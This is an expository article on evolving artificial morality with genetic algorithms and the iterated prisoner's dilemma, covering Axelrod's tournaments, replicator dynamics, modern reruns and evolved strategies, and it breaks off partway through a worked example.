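# Evolving artificial morality with genetic algorithms and repeated games

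## Games, selection and the idea of breeding moral agents

Research on evolving artificial morality combines computer science, evolutionary biology and moral philosophy. Researchers set up a game in which simple programs earn points from one another, instead of writing moral rules into a machine. They copy the programs that earn the most, alter some of the copies slightly, and run the game again. After many generations, they look at which behavior has become common, and in particular whether the surviving programs cooperate, share or keep agreements.

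Work on evolving artificial morality combines ideas from researchers with different aims. In the 1960s the computer scientist John Holland devised the genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection. According to *Genetic Algorithms* (Mitchell, 1995), he wanted to understand how adaptation works in nature and to bring its mechanisms into computers. The political scientist Robert Axelrod asked when self-interested parties will cooperate with no authority to make them. *The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod, 1984) takes its examples from senators, business firms and rival superpowers, and assumes self-interest because it makes cooperation hardest to explain. The philosopher Peter Danielson introduced the aim of building a moral machine, which neither Holland nor Axelrod had pursued, and his 1992 book put "virtuous robots" into games like those Axelrod studied. Hegde, Agarwal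 and Rao, in *Ethics, Prosperity and Society*, credit Danielson with coining the term "artificial morality" and with one of the first attempts to join computer simulation to ethics.

### Top-down and bottom-up approaches

Researchers in machine ethics, the field that tries to give computers and robots some capacity for moral decisions, later took up this work as one option among several. *Artificial Morality*, a 2005 paper by Allen, Smit and Wallach, described the field's main goal as designing agents that act as if they were moral agents, and divided strategies for reaching it into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid ones. The book *Moral Machines*, by Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, kept that division. It also set a modest standard called "functional morality", which an agent meets by regulating its own behaviour in light of the harms it may cause and the duties it may neglect, whether or not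 it is conscious.

A top-down designer starts from an ethical theory, such as utilitarianism or the golden rule, and builds the system's control architecture around it, while a bottom-up designer builds an environment in which the agent learns, develops or evolves. Wallach (2007), in *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots*, adds that a top-down theory defines right and wrong at the outset, whereas the goal in bottom-up work, if there is one, is more like an ideal that the process has to discover. Wallach lists evolution as a bottom-up model and names Danielson's simulations as an example.

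Much of the appeal of the bottom-up approach comes from the difficulty of codifying morality in rules. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, point out that moral principles often recommend incompatible actions or none at all, and that some look impossible to compute, since the consequences of an act have no natural end. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Learning Machine Morality through Experience and Interaction*, retell an Isaac Asimov story in which a robot bound by fixed laws puts its human colleagues in great danger by standing still, because moving either way would bring it closer to breaking one of those laws. If some human moral dispositions evolved, as some game theorists and evolutionary psychologists hold, then perhaps a programmer could evolve them again in software instead of codifying them.

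Wallach reported that hope but doubted it. Evolution needs a criterion of fitness, and in another article that year Wallach (2007) asked how anyone would specify the survival of the "most moral" or of the just. He also raised the possibility that greed is essential to evolution, in which case evolved agents may be greedy too. Tennant and colleagues add that bottom-up methods in general need a great deal of experience, exploit badly specified rewards, and may settle on inefficient norms in dilemmas. They place top-down and bottom-up methods at opposite ends of a continuum, with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's rankings of a language model's outputs steer its further training, near the bottom-up end. They prefer mixtures of the two. In an interview, *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010), Allen similarly argued that human moral agency combines both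 kinds of process, often on different time scales.

Most of the simulations avoid Wallach's question by selecting for points in a game rather than for morality. Any decent conduct that appears must then earn enough points to survive selection, which makes its appearance informative and the choice of game very important. By far the most common choice is the prisoner's dilemma.

### The prisoner's dilemma

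Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* relates that they had two colleagues play it a hundred times in succession. The story about prisoners came from Albert Tucker, who wanted to explain the game to psychologists. In Mitchell's version the police hold Alice and Bob in separate cells. If only one testifies, that one goes free and the other serves five years. If both testify they serve four years each, and if neither does, two years each. Subtracting the years from five gives the standard payoffs, listed here for the player who chooses the row:

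| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R = 3 (reward) | S = 0 (sucker's payoff) |
| **Defect** | T = 5 (temptation) | P = 1 (punishment) |

"Cooperate" here means cooperating with the other prisoner by staying silent. If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defection is better in both cases, so a player who cares only about points will defect. The same reasoning holds for the other player, so they get 1 point each when they could have had 3.

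Two conditions define the game in general. The payoffs must run in the order T > R > P > S, and R must exceed the average of T and S. The second condition means players can't escape the dilemma by taking turns exploiting each other. With these numbers, turn-taking would earn each player an average of 2.5 points a round, compared with 3 for steady cooperation.

An older version of the same entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why the prisoner's dilemma interested moral philosophers. Morality does not always require people to help others at their own expense or forbid them to benefit themselves. Yet both players in the game prefer the result of two altruistic moves to the result of two selfish ones, and David Gauthier and others concluded that this holds an important lesson about the nature of morality. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* describes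 a parallel problem in engineering, where autonomous agents that respond to individual rewards have little incentive to cooperate as a group.

### Repetition and reciprocity

When the same two players meet repeatedly and remember earlier rounds, they can base their moves on what happened before. A strategy in this iterated game is a rule that specifies a move for every possible history of play. Always Defect defects regardless of the history. Tit for Tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move; it won both of the computer tournaments that Axelrod organised around 1980.

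But repetition alone is not enough to sustain cooperation. If both players know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, because there are no later rounds to affect. Each can foresee this, so they have no reason to cooperate in the second-to-last round either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Axelrod therefore concentrated on games of indefinite length. A simple way to model them is to let the game continue after each round with a fixed probability δ. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* gives the expected number of rounds as 1/(1 − δ), so a 90% chance of continuing gives ten rounds on average.

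Biologists call this direct reciprocity, in which I help you because you have helped me or may do so later. *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) gives a condition for it in a simplified game where a helper loses c and the recipient gains a larger amount b. If w is the probability of another round, two Tit for Tat players each collect b − c per round, for an expected total of (b − c)/(1 − w). A constant defector who meets Tit for Tat collects b once and nothing afterwards. The first total is larger exactly when w > c/b. So when the recipient gains three times what the helper loses, the probability of another round has to exceed one third.

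Indirect reciprocity does not require the same two parties to meet twice. A player helps those who are known to have helped others, and by helping earns a reputation that third parties will reward. Nowak compares direct reciprocity to barter and indirect reciprocity to money. Cooperation can evolve through indirect reciprocity only if q > c/b, where q, the probability of knowing the other party's reputation, replaces the w in the rule for direct reciprocity.

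### One cycle of a genetic algorithm

Researchers model selection among strategies in two main ways, of which the genetic algorithm is the more literal. In *The Evolution of Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Axelrod (1987) applied it to a population of twenty strategies for the game. One generation went as follows.

1. Code each strategy as a string of letters. A round has four possible outcomes, so three remembered rounds have 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible histories. A strategy needs one letter for each, C for cooperate or D for defect. Six more letters supply an imaginary past for the opening moves. That makes a "chromosome" of 70 letters, and the first population consists of random strings.
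2. Score each string by playing it. Every strategy met eight opponents, which Axelrod had chosen to represent the entries in the second tournament, in games of 151 moves. Its fitness was its average score.
3. Select parents. A strategy with an average score got one mating, a strategy one standard deviation above the average got two, and a strategy one standard deviation below got none.
4. Cross the parents over. The program pairs the parents at random, cuts both strings at the same place and swaps the ends. If one parent is all C's and the other all D's, a cut after the third letter gives one child with three C's and sixty-seven D's, and another with three D's and sixty-seven C's.
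5. Mutate the children by flipping a letter here and there. Axelrod's rate averaged one flip for every two chromosomes.

The children replace their parents and the cycle repeats. Axelrod ran it for fifty generations. There were 2⁷⁰ possible strings, roughly 10²¹, which was too many to try them all.

A smaller example shows how crossover can produce new behavior. Mitchell describes strategies that remember only one round. Leaving aside the opening move, each needs four letters: what to do after both cooperated, after I cooperated and you defected, after I defected and you cooperated, and after both defected. Tit for Tat is CDCD and Always Defect is DDDD. Cutting both in the middle and swapping the halves gives CDDD and DDCD. The first child cooperates until either player defects, then never cooperates again. The second cooperates only after a round in which it defected and the other player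 cooperated. Nobody designed these two rules, and neither behaves like either parent. Whether they survive depends on how they do in the next round of scoring.

An important choice in the scoring step is which opponents the strategies face. Axelrod's eight opponents stayed the same across generations. In a further set of runs, the twenty strategies played one another, so each generation changed the conditions for the next. Researchers still use genetic search on iterated games. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games*, for example, combines it with deep reinforcement learning.

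### The replicator equation

The second method does without chromosomes and chance. It takes a fixed list of strategies, imagines a population so large that random fluctuations cancel out, and tracks only what share of the population uses each strategy. Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker introduced the equation in 1978. If xᵢ is the share of strategy i, fᵢ its average score against the present population, and f̄ the average score of everybody, then

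dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄).

A strategy that scores above the average becomes more common, and the larger the margin, the faster it spreads. The score fᵢ comes from the payoff table, weighted by how often strategy i meets each rival. In the standard version, everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. The equation applies equally well to biological reproduction and to people imitating whoever is doing well.

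With only two strategies, A at share x and B at share 1 − x, the average is f̄ = x·f(A) + (1 − x)·f(B), and the equation reduces to

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[f(A) − f(B)].

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, when a share x of the population cooperates, a cooperator averages 3x and a defector averages 5x + 1(1 − x) = 1 + 4x. The defector's lead is 1 + x, which is positive for any x, so cooperators dwindle towards zero from any mixed starting point. If nearly everyone cooperates at first, the population's average score falls from near 3 to 1. Nowak stresses that natural selection can make a whole population steadily worse off when fitness depends on what others do.

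The replicator equation cannot introduce new strategies, so a strategy that is missing at the start stays missing. A genetic algorithm can, by chance, produce rules that its programmer never thought of. The equation's advantage is that it gives an exact answer that anyone can check by hand.

### Tit for Tat against Always Defect

Suppose the game lasts ten rounds and the only strategies are Tit for Tat and Always Defect. Two Tit for Tat players cooperate throughout and earn 10 × 3 = 30 each. When Tit for Tat meets a defector, it cooperates in the first round and defects in the remaining nine, earning 0 + 9 × 1 = 9, while the defector earns 5 + 9 × 1 = 14. Two defectors earn 10 × 1 = 10 each.

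| Score of | against Tit for Tat | against Always Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Tit for Tat** | 30 | 9 |
| **Always Defect** | 14 | 10 |

Let x be the share of Tit for Tat in a randomly mixing population. The average scores are

f(Tit for Tat) = 30x + 9(1 − x) = 9 + 21x

f(Always Defect) = 14x + 10(1 − x) = 10 + 4x.

Tit for Tat scores higher when 9 + 21x > 10 + 4x, or x > 1/17. The replicator equation becomes dx/dt = x(1 − x)(17x − 1), so Tit for Tat dies out if its share starts below 1/17 (about 6%) and takes over if it starts above.

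The threshold is low because Tit for Tat gains much more against its own kind than it loses against defectors. Against a defector, it scores one point less than another defector would (9 against 10), because it cooperates in the first round. Against another Tit for Tat player, it scores 16 points more than a defector would (30 against 14), so even a small chance of meeting one can outweigh the likely one-point loss. With the same payoffs and n rounds, the threshold is 1/(2n − 3), which is one third for three rounds and 1/197 for a hundred. At two rounds it reaches 1, so Tit for Tat never gets ahead.

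Both strategies in this pair are evolutionarily stable, meaning that once either is common, a rare newcomer of the other kind cannot displace it. A common strategy is stable if it scores more against itself than the newcomer scores against it. If those scores tie, it must score more against the newcomer than the newcomer scores against itself. Always Defect is stable because it scores 10 against itself, while Tit for Tat scores 9 against it. Tit for Tat is stable because it scores 30 against itself, while Always Defect scores 14 against it. John Maynard Smith and George Price published the concept in 1973. Maynard Smith credited Price with the idea and remarked that Price was better at having ideas than at publishing them, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Evolutionary Game Theory*.

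A strategy can be stable against one rival but not against others. An unconditional cooperator also earns 30 from Tit for Tat and 30 from its own kind. It ties on both parts of the test, so selection does not keep it out, and defectors can easily exploit a population that fills up with unconditional cooperators. If the game always ends after exactly ten rounds, a strategy that plays Tit for Tat nine times and then defects earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32 from Tit for Tat, which beats 30. A random ending prevents this, and the table does not change if the average length is still ten rounds.

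The 1/17 barrier also leaves unexplained how cooperation starts, since the first Tit for Tat player in a population of defectors has nobody to cooperate with. Two traditional answers are that several cooperators have to appear at once or that they have to live close together. Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues, in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, found that a small population may need neither, because luck can carry one reciprocator past the barrier. A mutation that makes no difference to fitness takes over a population of N with probability 1/N, so they asked when a single Tit for Tat player has a better chance than that. If game scores have only a slight effect on reproduction, their condition for these ten-round payoffs is 14N > 43, which any population of four or more satisfies. With stronger selection, very large populations are unfavourable again,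 because the lone reciprocator's disadvantage while it is rare is too great.

### What evolves, whether it carries over, and whether it is moral

Calculation or experiment can show which strategy evolves in a given game. Here it was Tit for Tat, in a game of ten rounds with one rival strategy, randomly paired players and a large enough initial share of Tit for Tat players. Changing any of these conditions can change the result.

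Extending the result to other settings requires separate evidence. Members of a population that settled on Tit for Tat over ten rounds will still open with cooperation when they meet a stranger only once, and they will get nothing if the stranger defects. The strings of C's and D's contain no instructions for dividing a sum of money or for treating someone who has no move to make.

A strategy's score can't establish whether its conduct deserves to be called moral. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen and colleagues deliberately postponed this question, since an engineer can try to make machines behave acceptably without deciding whether they are genuine moral agents. A strategy might evolve reliably and work well everywhere, yet be merely prudent. Most people would readily call it moral to help somebody who can never repay the help, but such behavior might never evolve in a game that rewards only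 points.

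## Axelrod's prisoner's dilemma tournaments and their reproduction at scale

In Axelrod's two computer tournaments, people wrote strategies, a computer played them against one another, and the highest average score won. Axelrod simulated evolution only afterwards, by letting the strategies multiply according to their scores. He held a contest because no strategy is best against every opponent when the future matters enough. For example, the best reply to Always Defect is to defect every time, but the best reply to a player that cooperates until the first defection and then never cooperates again is never to defect. Axelrod therefore asked people who knew the game well to supply the opponents.

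### The two tournaments

For his first tournament, Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs and received fourteen from psychologists, economists, political scientists, mathematicians and sociologists. Every program played each of the others, a copy of itself, and Random, which cooperates half the time. Each game lasted 200 moves. Two players who always cooperated would earn 600 points each, and two who always defected would earn 200 each. Tit for Tat, the simplest of the fourteen programs, won with an average of 504 points per game. Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto submitted it.

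Eight entries were "nice", Axelrod's word for never defecting first (he overlooked defections in the last couple of moves). They took the top eight places, with averages between 472 and 504, while the best of the others averaged 401. One of the others, Joss, played like Tit for Tat, except that it defected one time in ten after the other player had cooperated. In its game against Tit for Tat, it first did so on move six. Tit for Tat defected in return on move seven, Joss defected on move eight, and they continued to alternate. After Joss made another unprovoked defection on move 25, both defected for the rest of the game. Joss finished ahead by 241 to 236, but both scores were far below the nice entries' averages.

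Axelrod later identified three programs that would have outscored Tit for Tat against the same entries. One was Tit for Two Tats, which defects only after its opponent defects twice in a row. Axelrod had sent it to prospective entrants as a sample program, but nobody submitted it.

For the second tournament, Axelrod gave the entrants a full report on the first. Entrants from six countries, many of them computer hobbyists, submitted 62 programs, and adding the program Random made 63 entries. The announced rules gave every move a 0.346% chance of being the last, so nobody could plan a defection for the final round. Anyone could have submitted Tit for Tat, but only Rapoport did, and he won again.

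Some entrants had concluded from the report that it pays to be forgiving, and others that it pays to exploit forgiving players. An entry called Tester defects on the first move and switches to Tit for Tat if the other player retaliates. If not, it soon settles into defecting every other move. Tit for Two Tats never sees two defections in a row from Tester, so it never retaliates. John Maynard Smith submitted Tit for Two Tats this time, and it came 24th. Tester came 46th because too many of its opponents retaliated. All but one of the top fifteen entries were nice, compared with only one of the bottom fifteen.

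Axelrod then simulated further rounds in which each program's share of the population grew or shrank with its score. Harrington, the only program in the top fifteen that was not nice, spread for about 200 generations by exploiting weaker programs. As those disappeared, it declined too, and it was extinct by generation 1,000. Tit for Tat led throughout and was still growing faster than any other program at the end.

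Axelrod attributed Tit for Tat's success to four properties. It is nice, retaliates at once, forgives after a single retaliation, and behaves clearly enough for other players to adapt to it. He also advised players not to envy the other player's score. Tit for Tat cannot outscore its opponent in any game, because it never defects more often than the opponent. It won both tournaments by reaching good joint results with many opponents.

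### When Tit for Tat is stable

A population that has adopted Tit for Tat might still be vulnerable to a newcomer with a better idea. Axelrod worked out when no newcomer can do better. Here w is again the probability of another move, or more generally the weight of the next move relative to the current one. Tit for Tat remembers only one move, so the most profitable way to play against it repeats a pattern of at most two moves. That leaves three candidates: always cooperate, always defect, or alternate between defecting and cooperating. At the standard payoffs their totals against Tit for Tat are

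always cooperate: 3 + 3w + 3w² + … = 3/(1 − w)

always defect: 5 + w + w² + … = 5 + w/(1 − w)

alternate: 5 + 0 + 5w² + 0 + … = 5/(1 − w²).

Cooperating does at least as well as constant defection when 3 ≥ 5(1 − w) + w, which gives w ≥ 1/2. It does at least as well as alternation when 3(1 + w) ≥ 5, which gives w ≥ 2/3. Both conditions must hold, so the threshold is 2/3, or an average of three moves per game. In general, w must be at least as large as both (T − R)/(T − P) and (T − R)/(R − S). At w = 0.9, cooperation earns 30, constant defection 14 and alternation 26.3.

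Axelrod's "collective stability" is weaker than evolutionary stability because it rules out only newcomers that score strictly more than the natives. Unconditional cooperators can therefore still drift into a Tit for Tat population. Always Defect is also collectively stable for any w, but a small group of Tit for Tat players can invade it if they meet one another often enough. At w = 0.9, the scores are the same as in the ten-round game above. If a share p of the group's games are between its own members, the group outscores the defectors when 30p + 9(1 − p) > 10, or p > 1/21 (about 5%).

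These results hold for any newcomer, but they assume that everybody already plays Tit for Tat or Always Defect. They do not show how Tit for Tat would do among a mixture of other strategies, so Axelrod relied on the tournaments for that.

### Rerunning the second tournament

The code for Axelrod's first tournament is lost. The 63 strategies of the second survive in Fortran on a University of Michigan web page, but without the final program that ran the tournament. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) made the code run again. They changed only what modern compilers required and wrote an interface that calls each original function from Python. Each turn, the function receives the opponent's last move, the turn number, both scores, a random number and the player's own last move, and returns 0 to cooperate or 1 to defect.

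Matches ran on Axelrod-Python, an open-source library of strategies and tournament tools. In *An open framework for the reproducible study of the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2016) had presented the library as a remedy for the way researchers often tested a new strategy against opponents of their own choosing and published too little for anyone to repeat the test.

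Axelrod drew five game lengths in advance and used them for every pair, but his 1980 article lists only four: 63, 77, 151 and 308 moves. The article gives an average of 151, so the missing length must be 156. The original random numbers are also lost, so Knight and colleagues ran the tournament 25,000 times.

| Entry | Author | Original rank | Rank in the reruns | Average score per move | Reruns won |
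|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | Anatol Rapoport | 1 | 1 | 2.878 | 63.2% |
| k42r | Otto Borufsen | 3 | 2 | 2.861 | 31.4% |
| Harrington (k75r) | Paul Harrington | 8 | 5 | 2.826 | 2.3% |
| k32r | Charles Kluepfel | 10 | 6 | 2.817 | 0.8% |
| Champion (k61r) | Danny Champion | 2 | 12 | 2.791 | 0% |

Axelrod's main result holds up in the reruns. Tit for Tat has the highest average, the same entry still comes last, and most of the 40 strategies that changed rank moved by only one to three places. But more than a third of the reruns had a different winner. With different random numbers in 1980, Borufsen's k42r might well have become the famous strategy. It usually plays much like Tit for Tat, with added rules for breaking out of mutual or alternating defection. Every 25 moves it checks how often the opponent has cooperated, and it switches to defecting if the opponent looks random or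 very uncooperative.

Champion fell from second place to twelfth, the largest discrepancy near the top of the ranking. Knight and colleagues found that its code never resets its count of the opponent's cooperative moves, so the total from one match can carry over into the next. They used a corrected version. Nobody knows whether the bug affected the original results, because it would have had no effect if Axelrod ran each match separately. A new version of Champion, written from Axelrod's published description, also fell well down the ranking. The corrected program finished ahead of the second- or third-placed strategy in only one of the 25,000 reruns, so luck is unlikely to explain its original rank. Axelrod may have used a different version of the code, or an older compiler may have treated it differently.

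### Why the field suited Tit for Tat

The reruns also recorded how often players cooperated, which the original reports did not include. On average, players in the second tournament cooperated on 75% of their moves, and only strategies in the bottom 14% of the ranking cooperated less than half the time. Tit for Tat cooperated on 92% of its moves.

This is unsurprising, given who entered. All the entrants had read that Tit for Tat won the first tournament and that niceness pays. Thirty-nine of the 62 submitted nice programs, and many wrote variations on Tit for Tat or programs that would get along with it. Even the exploitative entries often backed off against it, as Tester did at the first retaliation. Axelrod himself suggested that Tit for Tat may have succeeded partly because other entrants anticipated it. When most opponents will cooperate indefinitely with anyone who reciprocates, a player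 has little to gain from a more elaborate rule.

Axelrod checked whether Tit for Tat's win depended on the mix of entries. He built six hypothetical tournaments that gave extra weight to different kinds of program, and Tit for Tat won five and came second in the other. But all six used the same 63 strategies, so a tougher test needs opponents from outside that set.

### Adding new opponents

Axelrod-Python contains 209 strategies that were not in Axelrod's second tournament. Knight and colleagues played all 272 strategies against one another, with 250 repetitions of each match length. From those scores they worked out which strategy would have won if Axelrod had received one, two, three or four extra entries, for every possible combination of them, about 78.8 million tournaments.

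| Extra entries | Tournaments | Won by Tit for Tat | Won by k42r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 209 | 84.7% | 14.8% |
| 2 | 21,736 | 71.7% | 26.9% |
| 3 | 1,499,784 | 60.8% | 36.6% |
| 4 | 77,238,876 | 75.4% | 21.7% |

The 63% in the reruns is a share of random draws, whereas the 84.7% is a share of line-ups, each with one winner based on scores averaged over many repetitions. Averaging removes most of the luck, so the higher figure does not mean that an extra opponent helps Tit for Tat. It is more telling that the new entries won fewer than 2% of the tournaments, even with four of them in the field. It is very hard for a new entry to come first as long as the original 63 make up nearly all the opposition.

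Knight and colleagues also added to Axelrod's field the strategies from a small tournament that Stewart and Plotkin ran in 2012, with modest effects. That tournament featured zero-determinant strategies, which hold the two players' scores in a fixed linear relationship and in some versions give their user the larger share. With these additions, cooperation stayed at about 73%. A generous zero-determinant strategy came first, k42r second and Tit for Tat fourth.

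Noise did more damage. When each move had a 1% chance of being flipped, average cooperation among the original 63 programs fell from 75% to 65%. Tit for Tat, which can turn one accidental defection into a long exchange of retaliation, dropped below k42r, which came tenth. The winner cooperated on 61% of its moves, and Tit for Tat on 70%. Knight and colleagues point out that the test is somewhat unfair, because many entrants would have written more forgiving programs if the rules had mentioned noise.

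In the full field of 272, Tit for Tat is not among the top 16. Eleven of those 16 are strategies trained with evolutionary algorithms or particle swarm optimisation, a related search method. The best of the original entries is k42r, in 16th place, with 2.735 points per move against the winner's 2.802. Average cooperation is about 63%. The leading strategies cooperate strongly with one another but not with lower-ranking opponents, and they appear to gain by exploiting weaker opponents. When Knight and colleagues added noise to this field, some of the more complicated 1980 entries did better. The best of them came fifth with 1% noise and third with 5%.

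However, the trained strategies also had an advantage, because their training had covered much of the 272-strategy field. Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, trained them against more than 170 opponents, including many well-known strategies. Tit for Tat did well against strategies whose designers had prepared for it, but its ranking also depended on the field, so neither ranking settles which strategy is best in general.

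### The revised list of winning properties

Varying the opponents would give a fairer comparison. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma strategies*, ran about 45,600 tournaments, each with a random selection of between 3 and 195 strategies. Each tournament had a fixed length, a random ending, noise, or both noise and a random ending. No strategy did well in all four settings. An earlier version of the study, Glynatsi and Knight (2020), *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance*, reports that Tit for Tat's median finish in the standard tournaments was about a third of the way down the ranking.

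Glynatsi and colleagues then looked at what the successful strategies had in common and rewrote Axelrod's advice.

| Property | Axelrod | Glynatsi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Envy | Don't try to outscore the other player | Be a little envious |
| Niceness | Never defect first | Be nice if there is no noise or the game is long |
| Retaliation | Answer a defection at once | Retaliate readily, above all in short games |
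| Forgiveness | Return to cooperation after retaliating | Be generous when there is noise |
| Cleverness | Keep your behaviour simple and clear | Cleverness is fine |
| Environment | (no separate rule) | Adjust to how much the others cooperate |

Much of Axelrod's original advice still holds. In standard tournaments, strategies tended to rank higher if they kept cooperating after mutual cooperation and lower if they cooperated after mutual defection. There is also a strong case against simplicity, since ten of the top fifteen strategies in standard tournaments were trained ones with fairly complicated rules. Two others, though, ranked that high because they knew how long the game would last, which Axelrod's second tournament did not reveal, and defected in the final two rounds.

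The evidence for envy is less direct. Glynatsi and colleagues measured how closely each strategy resembled an extortionate zero-determinant strategy, and found that winners were somewhat extortionate. Fully extortionate strategies did badly, perhaps because they try to exploit everyone and can't return to cooperation with a strong opponent. Their explanation is that winners cooperate with strong players and exploit weak ones. They did not record individual matches, so this explanation rests on earlier work with the trained strategies. The matches in the 272-strategy field fit it.

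The rule "adapt to the environment" also holds only loosely. In most of the settings, winners typically cooperated about as often as the average player in their tournament. But Tit for Tat won in Axelrod's field while cooperating on 92% of its moves, well above the average of 75%, and the winner among the 272 cooperated on 76%, well above the average of 63%. Across these cases, though, winners cooperate less in less cooperative fields.

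### Moral advice from a league table

Axelrod drew a cautious moral from Tit for Tat's success. He wrote that the golden rule seems to recommend unconditional cooperation, but that this gives exploiters a reason to continue, and they will exploit other people too. Reciprocity makes exploitation unprofitable, and people who practice it ask for no more than they concede. He did not think reciprocity was the height of morality, but Tit for Tat had won by promoting a mutual interest without taking advantage of anyone's weakness, and he doubted that a moral person could do much better.

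The winning strategies in the larger field exploit weak opponents, but a high rank is not evidence that a way of behaving is morally sound. If it were, the new results would be an argument for exploiting the weak. Axelrod's arguments that reciprocity protects third parties and offers equal terms are no weaker now that Tit for Tat has dropped out of the top 16, because they do not depend on which strategy won. The tournaments measure how well a given policy scores among particular opponents.

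A strategy's success in a tournament depends partly on the organisers' choices. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, reanalysed data from the first tournament and concluded that Tit for Tat's success depended on the tournament's design, the criterion of success and the exact payoffs. (The first author is Amnon Rapoport, not the Anatol Rapoport who submitted Tit for Tat.) If the organisers had counted games won, Tit for Tat would have scored zero. Entrants can also raise their scores by colluding. Glynatsi and Knight recount that in an anniversary tournament in 2004, a team from Southampton University entered 60 programs that could recognise one another and worked together to raise one member's score. Three of them finished at the top, which had little to do with how well they treated other teams' programs.

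The rule about adapting is the hardest part of the revised advice to accept as a moral principle. It makes sense for a player who wants points, because generosity loses more points where fewer players return it. But people do not usually think their obligation to deal fairly weakens when their neighbours behave worse. And if everyone followed the rule, it would not stop the general level of cooperation from falling.

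## Strategies bred by genetic algorithms

People wrote all the programs in Axelrod's tournaments, and many entrants in the second had Tit for Tat in mind. In 1987 Axelrod instead used the genetic algorithm described earlier to evolve strategies for the same game. It started from random strings of C's and D's and selected them only for the points they scored. If the strings came to reciprocate, it would be because reciprocating scored well against the opponents they faced.

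### What Axelrod's algorithm found

Six of the 70 letters in each string specified the imaginary past, with one move for each player in each of three rounds. A strategy looked up its first move as if those rounds had happened, so a string with six C's there opened with its reply to three rounds of mutual cooperation. From the fourth move on, the strategy's choices depended only on moves made in the actual game.

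Axelrod could use eight fixed opponents because a rule's scores against them explained 98% of the variation in its score against the whole field. A string's fitness was the average of those eight scores, weighted to match the full field as closely as possible. The algorithm therefore searched for strategies that would have done well in the second tournament. Axelrod repeated the fifty-generation run forty times, each time with twenty new random strings.

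Tit for Tat scores 428 on this measure. In most runs the median string ended up doing about as well, and the evolved strategies made the same choice as Tit for Tat 95% of the time. Five replies appeared in the vast majority of them:

| Last three rounds | Reply | Axelrod's name for it |
|---|---|---|
| Both players cooperated in all three | C | Don't rock the boat |
| Both cooperated twice, then the other player alone defected | D | Be provocable |
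| This player alone defected, then the other player alone did, then both cooperated | C | Accept an apology |
| The other player alone defected, then both cooperated twice | C | Forget |
| Both defected in all three | D | Accept a rut |

Like Tit for Tat, most of the evolved strategies cooperated almost completely with seven of the eight opponents. They did badly only against Adjuster, an entry that varies its rate of defection to try to exploit the other player.

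### The runs that beat Tit for Tat

In eleven of the forty runs, the median strategy scored 450 or more. Mutual cooperation on every move would earn 3 × 151 = 453, so these strategies did nearly as well as if all eight opponents had always cooperated with them. They broke Axelrod's first rule by always defecting on the first move, and sometimes on the second, and used the other player's response to work out whom they were facing. With most opponents they then "apologized" and settled into cooperation, but they exploited the one opponent of the eight that was exploitable. None of the programs that people had submitted could do this, although the probing lost the evolved strategies some cooperation with two other opponents.

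Simple arithmetic shows why the trick is worthwhile and why most runs missed it. Suppose a player defects once against Tit for Tat and then cooperates whatever happens. It earns 5 on the first move, 0 on the second, when Tit for Tat retaliates, and 3 on each of the remaining 149, for a total of 452, one point less than it would have earned by cooperating throughout. Suppose instead that a mutation changes only the opening move of a strategy that otherwise plays Tit for Tat. The two players then take turns retaliating until the game ends, and the mutant earns 5 on every other move, for a total of 380. A mutation that adds an opening defection therefore lowers a strategy's score sharply unless the strategy can already restore cooperation afterwards.

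Axelrod explained the other runs in a similar way. Once a population had settled on reciprocity, the first steps towards the better strategy lowered a player's score, so selection removed them. He had not expected any strategy to do much better than Tit for Tat, and he learned otherwise only because he ran the simulation many times. He also did forty runs with one parent per child. Five produced the superior strategies, compared with eleven of the two-parent runs. He concluded that crossover helps the search, but the difference is only just significant at the usual 5% level, and only on a one-sided test.

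Axelrod doubted that the strategies in the eleven populations would do well elsewhere, because they had adapted to eight opponents in fixed proportions. He therefore did not conclude that they were better than Tit for Tat in general. In a population where unsuccessful strategies dwindle, the opponent they exploited would have become rarer and they would have lost their advantage, as happened to the strategy Harrington in his earlier simulation. Here that opponent remained equally common in every generation, however badly it did.

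In Axelrod's ten further runs, where the strategies played one another, a strategy's fitness was its average score against the other nineteen. Cooperation fell at first, because random strategies mostly do not respond to what the other player does, and defecting is the best response to an unresponsive player. The trend reversed after ten or twenty generations, when some strategies had begun to reciprocate cooperation. These strategies did very well with each other and lost little to constant defectors, so they spread and average scores rose.

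### Decoding a string by hand

A strategy that remembers only one round needs just four letters and an opening move, which is short enough to read directly. Take CDDC, with C as the opening move. In the order used earlier, the letters are its replies when both players cooperated, when it cooperated and the other defected, when it defected and the other cooperated, and when both defected. Against Always Defect it plays as follows:

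| Round | CDDC | Always Defect | Points | Letter that gives the next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | D | 0 and 5 | second (D) |
| 2 | D | D | 1 and 1 | fourth (C) |
| 3 | C | D | 0 and 5 | second (D) |
| 4 | D | D | 1 and 1 | fourth (C) |

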